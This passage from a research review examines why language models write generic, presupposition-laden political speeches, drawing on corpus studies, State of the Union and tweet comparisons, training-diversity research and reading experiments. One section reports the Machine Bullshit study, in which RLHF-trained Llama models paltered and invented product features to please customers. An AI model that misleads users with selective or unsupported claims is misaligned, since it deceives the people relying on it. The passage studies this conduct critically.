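| Put in place | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Promote | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Total | 11 / 2 | 13 / 10 | 10 / 4 | 17 / 2 | 51 / 18 |
| Per 1,000 characters | 1.5 / 0.2 | 1.7 / 0.9 | 1.3 / 0.4 | 2.5 / 0.2 | 1.7 / 0.4 |

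Garassino and colleagues describe their rates as occurrences per thousand words, but the figures are correct only as occurrences per thousand characters. GPT-4's speeches for Schlein, for example, contain 17 of these verbs in 6,859 characters, or 2.5 per thousand characters. Words in the ChatGPT 3.5 study average a little over five characters, so the rates per thousand words would be about nine for GPT-4 and two for the politicians. With either unit, GPT-4 used the verbs about four times as often as the politicians.

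"Defend" contributes little to the gap, since the politicians used it almost as many times as GPT-4 did, though in longer texts. "Protect", "reinforce" and "promote" contribute more, since GPT-4 used them 23 times in total and the politicians only once. The "put in place" row is misleading because all three uses are of the Italian phrase *mettere al centro*, which means "put at the centre". The French phrase it is paired with in the study, *mettre en place*, does mean "put in place".

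Macron accounts for ten of the politicians' 18 uses of the six verbs, and all ten are "defend" or "build". Le Pen, Meloni and Schlein used the verbs a total of eight times, while GPT-4 used them 38 times when writing as these three. So the gap is much wider for them than for Macron, a sitting president.

The choice of verbs may exaggerate the gap. The researchers chose the six verbs after finding that change-of-state verbs were especially common in ChatGPT's texts, and verbs that are common across the whole corpus tend to be ones that GPT-4 repeats. The list omits standard examples such as "stop" and "continue". The count shows that GPT-4 favours these six verbs, but not how much more often it uses change-of-state verbs in general. "Protect", like "defend", may not be a true trigger.

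The table would be evidence of stock phrasing even if none of these verbs presupposed anything. GPT-4 used "protect", "build" and "reinforce" for every speaker and changed the object to suit each speaker's politics. For instance, it had Le Pen say that Europe should defend borders, and Macron say that it should defend "economic, cultural, and strategic interests".

Garassino and colleagues say the real politicians used "defend" with a much wider range of objects. They may well be right, but they neither quote the politicians' uses of the verb nor measure the variety. There are only ten such uses, six of them Macron's, so it is difficult to say how varied the other politicians' use is.

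### Who gets criticised

The clearest difference is in what speakers use presuppositions for. In both studies, ChatGPT used PMPs mainly to take stances. The politicians also took stances, but they criticised their rivals much more than ChatGPT did, and each had their own mix of purposes. In the ChatGPT 3.5 study, Meloni's real speeches leaned towards criticism, Macron's towards self-praise and Le Pen's towards praise of others. Le Pen, for example, called a mining district in northern France "so French, so popular and so patriotic".

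Both studies report a Cramér's V of .36 for this difference, but the value in the GPT-4 study seems to be wrong. When a table compares only two groups, V is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of cases. That gives √(49.19/388), or .36, for ChatGPT 3.5 and √(62.38/278), or .47, for GPT-4. If the chi-square is correct, the difference between GPT-4 and the politicians was larger than reported.

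The result also depends on how the annotators separated criticism from stance-taking. The codebook for the ChatGPT 3.5 study limited criticism to explicit attacks on political rivals and counted implicit criticism of an unspecified target as stance-taking. So Zingaretti's call "to get this country back on track" is stance-taking, although it presumably implies that somebody let the country go off track. Under this rule, a model that writes criticism without naming a target will score high on stance-taking. Part of what the studies measure as less criticism may therefore be vaguer criticism.

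Annotators found the functions hard to tell apart. In the GPT-4 study, their agreement on function had a Cohen's kappa of only .43 for the real speeches of Macron and Schlein, compared with .65 to .68 for GPT-4's texts, so the results for the politicians are less certain. If chance alone would have made the annotators agree on 40% of cases, a kappa of .43 would mean that they agreed on about 66%. Schlein's sentence "They canceled the only tool to fight poverty" shows the difficulty. It attacks the government, but the researchers classify its presupposition, that there was only one such tool, as stance-taking. The annotators discussed every disagreement and discarded the cases they couldn't settle.

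The choice of politicians also matters. Earlier research, some of it by the same team, found that politicians in office tend to use presuppositions for stance-taking, while opposition politicians tend to use them for criticism. Macron was the only one of the GPT-4 study's four speakers who was president or prime minister at the time. In the ChatGPT 3.5 study, he was also the only politician whose real and generated speeches used presuppositions for similar purposes (p = .93); the other three differed significantly from their imitations. With GPT-4, Macron's real and generated speeches also differed, though less clearly. A sample with more heads of government might have shown a smaller gap. But even when the prompts told ChatGPT to speak as opposition leaders, its speeches contained little criticism.

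The prompt excerpt from Macron's speech contained a good deal of self-praise, such as credit for creating industrial jobs, and ChatGPT 3.5 used self-praise almost as often as stance-taking when it continued the speech. One of Meloni's excerpts contained several critical PMPs, but the model's continuation was not especially critical. These are only two cases, but they suggest that ChatGPT 3.5 copied self-praise more readily than criticism.

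The preferences for certain triggers and for certain functions are linked. In the GPT-4 study, change-of-state verbs tended to go with stance-taking and definite descriptions with criticism, in both the model's and politicians' speeches (V = .56). This is because a noun phrase such as "your inhuman decree" can include an insult, while "build" and "protect" usually take an object that the speaker approves of. A model that avoids attacking people will therefore use fewer critical noun phrases, even if it has no preference about grammar.

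### Forty years of State of the Union addresses

A much larger comparison shows that some of this pattern also appears in English. *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?* (Savoy, 2025) compared 38 State of the Union addresses, by the six presidents from Reagan to Biden, with 740 versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The prompt named the president and the year, listed possible topics, and included the real address, so it contained the president's actual policies.

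Savoy counted words from lists that researchers had compiled for psychology and political communication. The table gives the share of all words that fall into each category.

| Category | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Six presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We", "us", "our" | 6.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| "He", "she" and related forms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Positive words, such as "hope" | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Negative words, such as "fear" | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
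| Achievement words, such as "win" | 5.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Symbolic words, such as "freedom" and "nation" | 5.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |

"We" is useful to a vague speaker because, as Savoy points out, it can mean the president and the cabinet, Congress, or the president and everyone listening, and the speaker doesn't have to specify which. The generated speeches almost never use "he" and never use "she", which suggests that they contain little about individual people. Savoy attributes the lack of these pronouns to the difficulty of matching a pronoun to the right person.

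The newer model, GPT-4o, was no less generic than GPT-3.5. It used "we" more often, fewer negative words, and about as many symbolic words.

Savoy compared whole vocabularies by scaling the longer of two texts down to the length of the shorter, adding up the differences in how often each word occurs, and dividing by twice the shorter length. The result is 0 for texts that use the same words equally often and 1 for texts with no words in common. By this measure, the real presidents formed one group and each model's imitations formed a separate group. GPT-4o's imitation of Biden was closer to its imitation of Reagan than to the real Biden. Within GPT-4o's group, the Republicans were still separate from the Democrats, much as GPT-4 gave left- and right-wing speakers different things to defend. The real presidents differed more from one another than the imitations did.

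A large weakness of the study is that the generated speeches are much shorter than the real ones. They average about 500 words for GPT-3.5 and 650 for GPT-4o, while the real ones run to several thousand. A president with an hour to speak can describe a tax credit in detail, but a 600-word version of the same speech may keep only the ideals. The word lists also don't account for context, so "freedom" counts as symbolic even in the name of an act of Congress.

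*Could generative AI become a ghostwriter for the US president?* (2025) repeated the comparison and added a third model, the Chinese DeepSeek-v3. All three used "we" and abstract words more often than the presidents did and wrote in a more optimistic tone, but DeepSeek-v3 came closest to the real speeches.

### Imitation tweets and parliamentary speeches

Tweets avoid the problem of length, since real ones are no longer than imitations. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared 3,000 real tweets each by Donald Trump and Barack Obama with imitations by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model wrote 3,000 tweets in each man's style.

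The models repeated themselves far more than the politicians did. Alsadhan's figures imply that Trump's real tweets contain about 5,000 different words, while the imitations contain from about 600 (Gemini) to 1,400 (Claude) in a similar amount of text. Obama's real tweets contain about 4,200, and the imitations around 700. Some of this difference comes from the study's design, because the models answered much the same short prompt thousands of times, always about economics or healthcare, while the real tweets came from different years.

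The imitations were also more predictable. Alsadhan measured this with perplexity, which shows how well a separate language model, the older GPT-2, can predict each next word. A perplexity of 64 means that predicting the next word was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 64 equally likely words. Obama's real tweets had a median perplexity of 64, against 28 for GPT-4o's versions, 25 for Gemini's and 18 for Claude's. Trump's had a median of 65, against 38, 52 and 32 for the same models in the same order. We would expect stock phrases to have low perplexity, but perplexity doesn't measure vagueness, since a sentence like "The Senate passed the bill on Tuesday" is both predictable and precise.

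These regularities make the imitations easy for a computer to recognise. A trained classifier distinguished real tweets from generated ones with about 95% to 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

In Alsadhan's comparison, all three models wrote far more positive tweets as Obama than he did himself, but they differed on Trump. On a scale where 100 is the most positive, the median for the real Trump's tweets was 20, compared with 76 for GPT-4o's imitation, 34 for Claude's and 3 for Gemini's. Gemini exaggerated Trump's negativity, which doesn't fit Alsadhan's conclusion that the models have a consistent positivity bias. The real Trump and the real Obama had the same median, 20.23, which suggests that this is the score for a tweet with no emotional words. Even so, Gemini's result shows that a model can write harsh political text when the persona seems to call for it, so the mildness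 of ChatGPT's Le Pen and Meloni may not be typical of all models.

In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) studied whether a speech generated for, say, a Labour member sounds like Labour. They trained five small open models on speeches from the British Parliament and evaluated 27,560 generated speeches, some from the trained models and some from the same models before that training.

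Their method turns each speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for speeches with similar content. It averages the embeddings of a party's real speeches, and a generated speech scores higher the closer its embedding is to that average. A second score measures how well a speech matches its intended position on the political spectrum, which runs from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). It multiplies the speech's similarity to the nearest position by 1 − d/12, where d is the distance between that position and the intended one. For example, a speech meant to be far left (−6) that came out closest to the centre (0), with a similarity of 0.6, would score 0.6 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.3.

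Training on real speeches improved the spectrum score for all five models and the party score for four. This shows that models can learn to sound more like a particular party, but not that they become more specific. Stock phrases may even raise the party score, because a speech made up of a party's most common lines should be close to the party's average. Koniaris and colleagues did not measure vagueness or presupposition. They scored the speeches with automatic measures and another language model, and no human judges checked the scores.

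### Can people tell the difference?

Garassino and colleagues warn that the differences they found are hard to detect without specialised tools, but they did not ask any readers. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, asked a cross-section of the British public to judge answers to questions from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer an audience. Participants judged a language model's impersonations of the panellists more authentic and more relevant than the panellists' real answers, and differences in style did not influence these judgments. According to The Decoder, the model was GPT-4 Turbo and the 948 participants did not know which answers were real. About half of the generated answers differed in content from what the person had said,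 but participants still found them authentic.

This result seems to conflict with one of Savoy's. On a standard formula for "authenticity", which gives higher scores for concrete words and references to oneself, the presidents averaged 31.5 out of 100, while GPT-3.5 scored 15.3 and GPT-4o 9.7. British participants apparently judged authenticity by something else. They may expect a politician to sound polished and general, in which case a generic answer would seem more typical of the speaker than the real one. Savoy also applied the formula to formal addresses, while the participants judged short answers to questions. Participants who thought an answer sounded authentic did not necessarily notice what it implied or agree with it.

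The newest models in these comparisons date from 2024, and no published study appears to have repeated the presupposition counts on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models may or may not show the same pattern. The results so far don't show a clear trend, since GPT-4o used "we" even more than GPT-3.5 did, while DeepSeek-v3 wrote more like a real president than either OpenAI model in the same comparison.

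## Why do language models fall back on stock phrases?

Garassino and colleagues found that ChatGPT keeps promising to build and defend things when it writes political speeches. There are several plausible explanations, but nobody appears to have tested them on those speeches. Some are the researchers' own conjectures, while others have support from experiments on stories, jokes and shopping advice.

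| Possible cause | How it would produce stock phrases | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | The model repeats phrases that are typical of political speeches | Conjectured by the corpus researchers, with indirect support |
| Training on example answers and human ratings | The model's answers become less varied and more typical | Tested, but not on political speeches |
| Safety training | The model avoids attacking rivals, which leaves general statements of what the speaker supports | Conjectured by the corpus researchers, who could not check it |
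| Short prompts | The model has no policy details to use | Tested only indirectly |

### Phrases typical of political speeches

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, gives a high probability to whatever usually comes next. In a political speech, "a better future" is a good guess after "Together, we can build".

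Garassino and colleagues conjecture that ChatGPT picks verbs that are typical of political speeches, combines them with their usual objects, and adjusts the objects to suit the politician. On this account, the disputable presuppositions appear because the phrases already contain them. A model can write "regain control" because those words are common in speeches, not to imply that control was lost. This resembles Orwell's less sinister explanation for ready-made phrases, which is that they save effort.

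The researchers also cite evidence that models rely on surface cues to handle presuppositions. In a 2022 test by Kabbara and Cheung, older models had to judge whether a sentence presupposed that Rose has a drawing. "Rose's drawing stunned the audience" does, but the models often gave the same answer for "Rose stunned the audience", which doesn't. These models classified sentences rather than writing speeches, so the test is only weak evidence about ChatGPT.

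Something besides prediction must push the model further towards typical wording. A model that perfectly reproduced the patterns of real speeches would use "build" and "protect" about as often as politicians do, but GPT-4 used the six verbs in the corpus study about four times as often.

### Training that makes answers less varied

To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers usually train it first on example answers, which it learns to imitate, and then on people's preferences between answers. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

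People seem to rate typical wording highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers to a question had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. They call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

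They then worked out what RLHF would do with such ratings. In their model, an answer's score is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so α measures the raters' bias. RLHF also includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best strategy under these conditions gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

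If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, and only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model would end a speech with "build a better future" half the time, with a promise about hospitals a quarter of the time, and with a joke the remaining quarter. If α equals β, γ is 2, and squaring the probabilities raises the share of "build a better future" from a half to two-thirds. If γ is 5, the share is 94%. Because the bias favors some answers over others that are equally good, it should matter most for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a rousing speech.

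The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. We can't put them directly into the formula, because the researchers estimated them from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. The estimates also came from ratings of ordinary chatbot answers, and raters might judge political speeches differently.

A bigger difficulty is that much of the variety disappears before preference training begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied the answers of Olmo 3 were after each stage of its training. Olmo 3 is an open model family whose developers release copies from every stage. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning when it learned from example answers, and only another 4% in preference training. A second version, trained on a broader mix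 of examples, lost 38% when it learned from them and 23% in preference training. The first version's loss was steeper, at 78%, on a set of prompts about values and contested topics.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable language models' short stories were to a base model from a different family. After training on example answers, Zephyr's stories became 24.9% less surprising per token, and OLMo-2's became 9.2% less surprising. Preference training did not make either model's stories any more predictable. The study covered two small models and ten story prompts.

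These results show that typicality bias isn't the only cause, but they don't refute it. The causes may also be connected. Other models, including GPT-4 for the second version, wrote the example answers for Olmo 3, and those models had already been through their own training. A stock phrase could spread from one model to the next this way, even if nobody rated the new model's answers.

Training does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models give more varied answers than the human data they should match.

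### The same ideas or the same words?

Most of this research measures repeated ideas, not the repeated wording that makes something a stock phrase. Karouzos and colleagues found that the trained models' vocabulary stayed as varied as the base model's or became more so, even as the meanings converged. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), different models' answers were also much more alike in meaning than in wording. These findings help explain why ChatGPT has both Macron and Le Pen call for a better future, but not why it uses the same words for both.

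Different models also sometimes produce the same wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. When they asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two models wrote the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes the match less surprising. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case.

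When researchers gave a model the same request repeatedly, its answers averaged above 0.8 on a similarity scale in 79% of cases, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That comparison exaggerates the repetition because any two answers to the same request share a topic, even if people write them. The researchers did not compare the model's answers with 50 human ones. They do not establish why different companies' models give similar answers, but suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on other models' output.

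Researchers sometimes call wording that models overuse "slop". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) quotes a definition that limits the term to phrases that are orders of magnitude more frequent in models' writing than in people's, including "formulaic constructions". Using six verbs four times as often as politicians do is mild by that standard, although counting whole phrases might give a higher ratio.

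### Pleasing answers with little content

Preference training can also reward answers that please people without informing them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech "bullshit" when the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models and compared how often Llama models produced four kinds of bullshit before and after RLHF.

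The table shows how much the share of responses containing each kind rose, apparently in percentage points. The shopping task was to help a customer choose a product. The advice task covered 100 assistant roles, such as financial adviser, and the political prompts were about rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories.

| Category | Meaning | Shopping | Advice | Political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
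| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive-sounding text with no substantive content | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | Qualifiers such as "some say" that avoid a firm claim | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

"Build a better future" would normally count as empty rhetoric. One of the study's examples is a sales pitch for a red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure".

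In the shopping task, Llama-2-7b had a list of product features that the customer couldn't see. One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the model wrote that the list didn't specify the screen type for two of the three televisions and that the third was not OLED. After RLHF, it wrote that the first two could offer "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors, and a wider viewing angle". The model filled a gap in its information with attractive general language, as a speechwriter might when there is no policy to describe.

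Liang and colleagues also devised a Bullshit Index to measure indifference to truth. They ask the model whether a statement is true and treat the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief, p. Another model then reads the original answer and records whether it claimed that the statement was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ is the average for those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true.

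Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2, σ is about 0.316 and q is 0.5. That makes r about 0.95 and the index about 0.05, so the claims closely follow the beliefs. If it instead claims that only the statements with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 are true, μ₁ and μ₀ are both 0.5, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also scores about 0.05, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

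The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, which supports the idea that RLHF can make a model give less weight to accuracy. But the index only works for claims that can be true or false, so it can measure almost nothing in a slogan like "we will build a better future." The counts of empty rhetoric are more relevant to slogans.

Those counts have weaknesses, because a language model did the labelling and people often disagree about the labels. In a test, 1,200 participants judged a sample of answers, with ten people making each judgment. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from .18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims to .03 for weasel words. The model's labels matched the majority's in 70% of cases for empty rhetoric and 83% for weasel words. The model always matched the majority when at least 80% of people gave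 the same answer, but those cases were easy to label.

Weasel words rose most on political prompts, but they are also the category on which people agreed least. The labelling instructions count words such as "some", "might" and "could" as weasel words, though an honest answer to a disputed political question may need them. The RLHF comparison used only two small, now old models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, and trained them for immediate user satisfaction, so developers with other goals might get different results.

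Once the researchers accounted for the other three categories, empty rhetoric did not measurably worsen customers' choices in the shopping task, before or after RLHF. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, did worsen them, and its harmful effect nearly doubled after RLHF. A customer can ignore a remark about style and charm and still pick the right product, but a misleading fact is harder to ignore. Voters may not be able to ignore empty rhetoric as easily, since an election slogan may be most of what they hear.

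### Avoiding attacks on rivals

Garassino and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT criticised opponents so little because OpenAI's safety training had trained GPT-4 to avoid certain kinds of harmful output. A model that avoids attacks still has to fill the speech, and statements about what the speaker wants to build or protect are a safe choice.

This would explain both the lack of criticism and the preference for change-of-state verbs, but Garassino and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify it because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Other causes could have the same effect. Raters may prefer polite answers, and developers train models to reduce political slant, which might discourage attacks on any party. Liang and colleagues found that training for user satisfaction increased empty rhetoric and weasel words, so a model can become more evasive without safety training.

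In Alsadhan's comparison, Gemini wrote harsh tweets when writing as Trump, which is evidence against a general reluctance to be negative, but a tweet can be negative without attacking a named rival. A better test would be to request the same campaign speeches from an open model such as Olmo 3 before and after each stage of its training, and count the attacks on named rivals.

### What the prompt leaves out

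Garassino and colleagues gave ChatGPT no policy programme to work from. A model without one has to invent policies, recall the party's real ones, or keep to generalities, which carry the least risk of error.

Giving the model a party manifesto would test whether more detail makes the stock phrases disappear. The closest evidence comes from Savoy's prompts, which included the president's real address. The resulting speeches were much shorter, and still more generic than the real ones. More detail may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

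Giving a model a persona may itself encourage generalities. When Liang and colleagues added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political prompts, the share of answers with empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% for Llama-3.3-70b and from 9% to 32% for Gemini-1.5-flash. Asking a model to speak as Marine Le Pen also gives it a viewpoint, though a much more specific one. The same model labelled the answers here and in the RLHF comparison, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain Llama's ninefold increase.

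Garassino and colleagues mention that "chain-of-thought" prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers, might have produced better texts. But it might not have made the speeches less empty, since Liang and colleagues found that it increased empty rhetoric on their advice task, by 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini.

Other prompts can restore some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for a single answer. The models could evidently still produce less typical answers, but they tend to give the most typical one when asked for only one. The researchers tested poems, stories and jokes, not campaign speeches, and a more varied set of speeches could still be vague.

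Alsadhan deliberately kept the prompts short to see how models write by default. That study and the ChatGPT studies are therefore better evidence of what a casual user would get than of what a skilled speechwriter could get from the same model.

### When a model edits a human draft

Politicians' staff may also write a speech themselves and ask a model to polish it. Their draft supplies the missing detail, but the model may not keep it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models changed the meaning of people's essays as well as the style.

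In one experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who let the model write much of the text than among people without access. These heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to leave the writing to a model, which would account for some of the difference.

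The second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked three newer models to revise them using an expert's feedback. The students' own revisions made small changes in different directions, while the models made larger changes in much the same direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar.

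The researchers measured these changes with embeddings, which can respond to style as well as meaning, but some individual edits clearly changed the meaning. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only for grammar edits, wrote that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and dropped "perhaps".

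Other edits replaced personal details with stock phrases. A student had written that people are always looking for the "next thing" and joked that self-driving cars sounded like something from *Back to the Future*. When Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded the passage, it removed the reference to the film and used the phrase "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement".

The edited essays also contained 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the students' drafts, whereas the generated presidential addresses contained more "we" than the real ones. Negative words became more common in the edited essays but were rarer in the generated addresses. These opposite changes fit better with the idea that models move towards what is typical of each genre than with the idea that they have one cheerful style for everything, since academic essays tend to be impersonal and ceremonial speeches tend to be collective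 and hopeful.

Expert feedback reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. A speechwriter who tells a model exactly what to fix may therefore keep more of the original, but would still need to check that the model has not turned a promise to hire 500 nurses into one to strengthen healthcare.

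## Do people read vague and presupposed wording less critically?

People are more likely to miss a false detail when a sentence presupposes it than when the sentence asserts it. Experiments have shown this mostly with trivial details, such as whether a film contained a school bus. The evidence that people also read vague wording less critically is much weaker, since it consists of small differences in reading speed.

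### Why implied content might escape notice

Epistemic vigilance is the checking people do before they believe what they are told. Checking takes effort, and listeners can't check everything equally carefully because the next sentence arrives before they have finished with the last. According to the shallow-processing hypothesis, they save effort by understanding presupposed and vague content only roughly, without examining it, and so can accept false or exaggerated claims.

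*Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021) gives an evolutionary argument that people read presupposed claims less critically. The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins proposed in 1984 that animals evolved both to manipulate one another and to resist manipulation, and they called this resistance "sales-resistance". An assertion provokes it by showing that somebody wants to change our beliefs. If a politician says that America is no longer great, listeners may want to argue. "Make America great again" presupposes the same claim but presents it as something listeners already know, and people have little reason to check what they think they have already accepted.

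The argument for vague wording and implicatures is slightly different. Hearers fill in part of the meaning themselves, so that part feels like their own conclusion, and people tend to trust their own conclusions more than other people's.

Lombardi Vallauri also points out how often persuaders use such wording. In a corpus of about a million characters, implicit wording that conveyed questionable content made up 21% of the political speeches but only 0.08% of the university lessons. This difference in use doesn't show that the wording works on audiences.

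### Timing readers of vague sentences

In a self-paced reading experiment, participants press a button when they are ready for more text, and a computer records how long they take. Researchers often show one word or phrase at a time to see where readers slow down. Mannaioli and colleagues instead showed each short text as a whole and recorded one reading time for it.

The researchers wrote 33 Italian texts of about 30 words each, mostly about everyday situations, and made three versions of each. The table gives a shortened translation of one text, about Francesco preparing for his brother's birthday party, and the average reading time for each version across all the texts.

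| Context | Final phrase | Example | Reading time (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Vague | Many guests are coming and there are few glasses. Francesco takes some glasses. | 0.498 |
| Precise | Vague | Ten guests are coming and there are eight glasses. Francesco takes some glasses. | 0.502 |
| Precise | Precise | Ten guests are coming and there are eight glasses. Francesco takes two glasses. | 0.505 |

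Readers can work out that "some" means two in the middle version but not in the top version, so "some glasses" in the top version is an example of what Mannaioli and colleagues call marked vagueness.

The researchers recruited 392 native Italian speakers through university mailing lists. Participants took part at home on computers, phones or tablets, and each read eleven texts of each kind, never seeing two versions of the same text. To test whether attention mattered, the researchers gave one group no comprehension questions, another group questions after six of the texts, and a third group a question after every text. They excluded people who got half or more of the questions wrong or took over 15 minutes, which left 315, and later dropped another 13 who had too many unusable reading times.

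The researchers compared each reading time with the reader's average, then rescaled the results to a scale from 0 to 1. People read the texts with a vague context and a vague phrase slightly faster than the other two kinds (p = .043 and p < .001 after correction for multiple comparisons). The largest difference was only 0.007 on this scale, and the paper doesn't give it in seconds. The pattern did not differ significantly between the three groups.

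Mannaioli and colleagues conclude that readers probably don't look for the exact meaning of a vague expression. They add that this shallow reading makes people less vigilant, so a persuader can use vague wording to get questionable content past them.

### Is fast reading uncritical reading?

The experiment gives only weak support even to the claim that vague expressions are quicker to read, because the reading times cover the whole text. The top two versions in the table end with the same phrase and differ only in their context. Readers may have spent the extra time on the numbers "ten" and "eight", perhaps subtracting one from the other, rather than on "some glasses".

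We can isolate the effect of the vague phrase only by comparing "some glasses" with "two glasses" after the same context. That difference was not significant (p = .109). A fourth version, with a vague context and a precise phrase, would have allowed another such comparison. The researchers left it out to keep the experiment short and because they expected people to read precise expressions in much the same way in any context.

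Even a clear difference in reading speed could simply mean that vague words are easier to read. Readers have less to take in from "some glasses" than from "two glasses", and they may also check "two" against the numbers they have just read. Someone who reads "some glasses" quickly may still have understood it fully. Mannaioli and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and van Deemter in which people responded faster to "Choose the square with about 10 dots" than to "Choose the square with 6 dots". Green and van Deemter did not conclude that vagueness itself saves effort, partly because the advantage was not consistent across their tasks.

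The experiment also did not measure vigilance. Hardly anyone would want to dispute how many glasses Francesco takes, and the comprehension questions did not ask about the vague phrases. Mannaioli and colleagues describe two ways in which vagueness might lower vigilance. Readers might fill in the missing details themselves and then trust the result, or they might not look for the details at all. The fast reading in the experiment fits the second account, whereas slow reading would have fitted the first. Reading times can help us choose between these accounts, but they don't show whether vigilance fell.

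A better experiment would include false statements and count how many readers object to them. It would be hard to design fairly, because vague statements are harder to falsify. If unemployment has risen by a tenth, "unemployment has doubled" is false but "unemployment has got worse" is true, so a reader who objects only to the precise version isn't being careless about the vague one.

Shallow reading could also weaken a slogan. Readers who don't stop to ask what "regain control of our destiny" means may not notice that it implies control was lost, in which case they wouldn't come to accept that disputable claim.

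### Missing a false detail

Studies of presupposition have measured vigilance more directly, by testing whether people notice errors. In the best-known example, the "Moses illusion", Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", even though they knew the story is about Noah. People may have missed the error because the question presupposes that Moses took the animals, or because the two men are easy to confuse. The experiment had no version that asserted the error, so it can't show how much presupposition contributed.

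In 1988, Bredart and Modolo compared two statements. People noticed the error more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". But these sentences differ in which part they emphasise, and linguists disagree about whether they also differ in what they presuppose, as Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presupposition: accepted information or embraced beliefs?*

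Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, tested whether presuppositions can change what people remember. In one of the four experiments, 150 students watched a three-minute film in which a car hits a baby carriage. Some students then answered questions with a false presupposition, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", although the film showed no school bus. Others answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A week later, all the students answered the direct questions. Those who had first answered the questions with false presuppositions were wrong 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those who had answered direct questions both times.

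This is good evidence that a presupposition can leave a false memory. It is less clear that presupposing is more effective than asserting, because a direct question doesn't assert anything. Asking whether someone saw a school bus leaves open whether there was one. Giunta and colleagues add that the direct question draws attention to the bus, while the presupposing question is about the children. Students in the direct group also heard the same questions twice.

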